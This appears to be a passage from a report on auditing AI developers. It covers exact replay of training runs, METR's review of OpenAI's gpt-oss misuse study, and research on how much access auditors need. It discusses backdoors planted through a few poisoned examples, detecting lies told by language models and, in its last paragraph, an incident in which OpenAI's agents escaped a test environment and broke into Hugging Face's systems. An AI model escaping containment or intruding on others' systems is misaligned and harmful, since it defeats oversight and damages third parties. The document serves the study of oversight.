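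The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) develops the OLMo models that appear throughout this research. It reports that outsiders have used its open releases to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, trace where a model's reasoning came from, and study how models reuse human writing. In November 2026, it released Olmicro, a suite of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, along with code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training. All five share an architecture and training recipe, so researchers can compare sizes with both held constant. Researchers can also continue training from any checkpoint with a different recipe.

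Such a release allows a much stronger test of what caused a behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with 10% of users' mistakes at step 40,000 and 30% at step 41,000. A researcher can read the texts it was trained on between those steps and might find a set of flattering conversations. But a change in the learning rate or the delayed effect of earlier data might also explain the rise. To test this, the researcher can return to step 40,000 and train two copies, one with those conversations and one with other text in their place. If only the copy trained on the conversations reaches 30%, and the same thing happens with other random seeds, the conversations probably caused the change.

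### Replaying a training run

Researchers who use a fully open model still have to trust that its developer trained it only on the published data. They can't settle this by repeating the training on ordinary software, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and combine them in different orders, so two runs that follow the same recipe exactly end with slightly different weights.

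Donaghy and colleagues designed OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, to remove these differences. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order and rounds them the same way on every type of machine. Each random number depends only on a published seed and its position in the sequence. The training text also stays in the same order, however many processors share the work. The team released all the pretraining data, the code, and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

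An auditor can therefore replay a training step on a single consumer machine, such as a PC or a Mac, and check that the result matches the published record bit for bit. Replaying the whole run this way would take far too long, so the plan is for many auditors to check different steps until they have covered all of them.

Full coverage is important because a few checks would easily miss a small change. Suppose a developer secretly altered 5 steps out of 100,000 and auditors replayed 1,000 steps at random. Their chance of finding at least one altered step would be

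1 − (1 − 5/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Even if auditors covered every step, users would have to trust that enough of them were honest and had no ties to the developer.

Earlier methods offer weaker guarantees. In proof-of-learning, a developer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the steps. Proof-of-training-data similarly checks a developer's account of its data against a record of the training run. Because ordinary training isn't exactly repeatable, the verifier has to accept results that are close but not identical. Donaghy and colleagues warn that this tolerance could allow a backdoor, which may require only a few poisoned examples. The substitute batches found by Thudi and colleagues depend on the same tolerance, although later work found existing forgeries easy to detect. Exact replay allows no such tolerance, so a forger would have to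 find different data that produced identical updates, which would be extremely hard for a real model.

A successful replay shows that the published data and code produced the published weights. It doesn't show that the data is harmless, though anyone can now search the data. For OPEN-1B, the replay covers only pretraining. Developers also have to plan for replay before training starts. Even if OpenAI published all of gpt-oss's training data, outsiders probably still couldn't reproduce its weights exactly.

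### Records that OpenAI showed to METR

Some developers share records privately instead. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its study of how far someone could fine-tune the model for misuse. One reviewer, METR, received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned version of another model, o4-mini. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

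METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. For example, it asked OpenAI to report how often the model refused, so that readers could tell a refusal from a lack of ability. It also asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in biology protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not this one, so a "High" rating might depend heavily on it. An earlier version of the test overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added protocols with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data.

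OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table lists eight as implemented, including five of the six urgent ones. METR considered the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the "High" rating, only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them.

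The weights alone would not have revealed the fine-tuning data, the transcripts or OpenAI's reasons for rejecting some of the advice. Outsiders also couldn't have used the weights to improve the study before the release, because nobody outside OpenAI had them yet. Now that the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune gpt-oss and measure its score on ProtocolQA. But outsiders can't check whether that score falls below OpenAI's threshold, because they don't know what the threshold is.

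This kind of access comes with conditions. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, unlike researchers testing public weights, had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says that this didn't change its conclusions, but that it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

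### How much each kind of access helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model, more queries and more computing power. They trained small networks to act as auditors and gave them different combinations of the three. Access ranged from the model's outputs alone, through its probabilities, to the activations of more and more layers.

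The most useful resource depended on the task. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, and extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the classifier's internals. In a second task, the auditor had to detect when a developer had reported the model's response to a different input, and internal access was decisive. The second task resembles the problem of a host that answers auditors and customers differently.

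The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to one hidden layer brought most of the benefit, and more data and computing power helped modestly. Deeper access sometimes made detection worse for kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on, but more computing power still helped.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes substitute one resource for another. If a company refuses to share activations, for instance, an auditor might accept more queries instead. But these results come from auditors that trained on labelled examples, in two cases using small artificial classifiers, so the same trade-offs may not hold in a search for unknown problems in a commercial model. The experiments also didn't measure the value of documents or logs, though the researchers suggest this as an extension. Extra queries are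 unlikely to replace such records when an auditor needs to establish what a company knew or did.

The terms of an investigation can matter as much as the type of access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.
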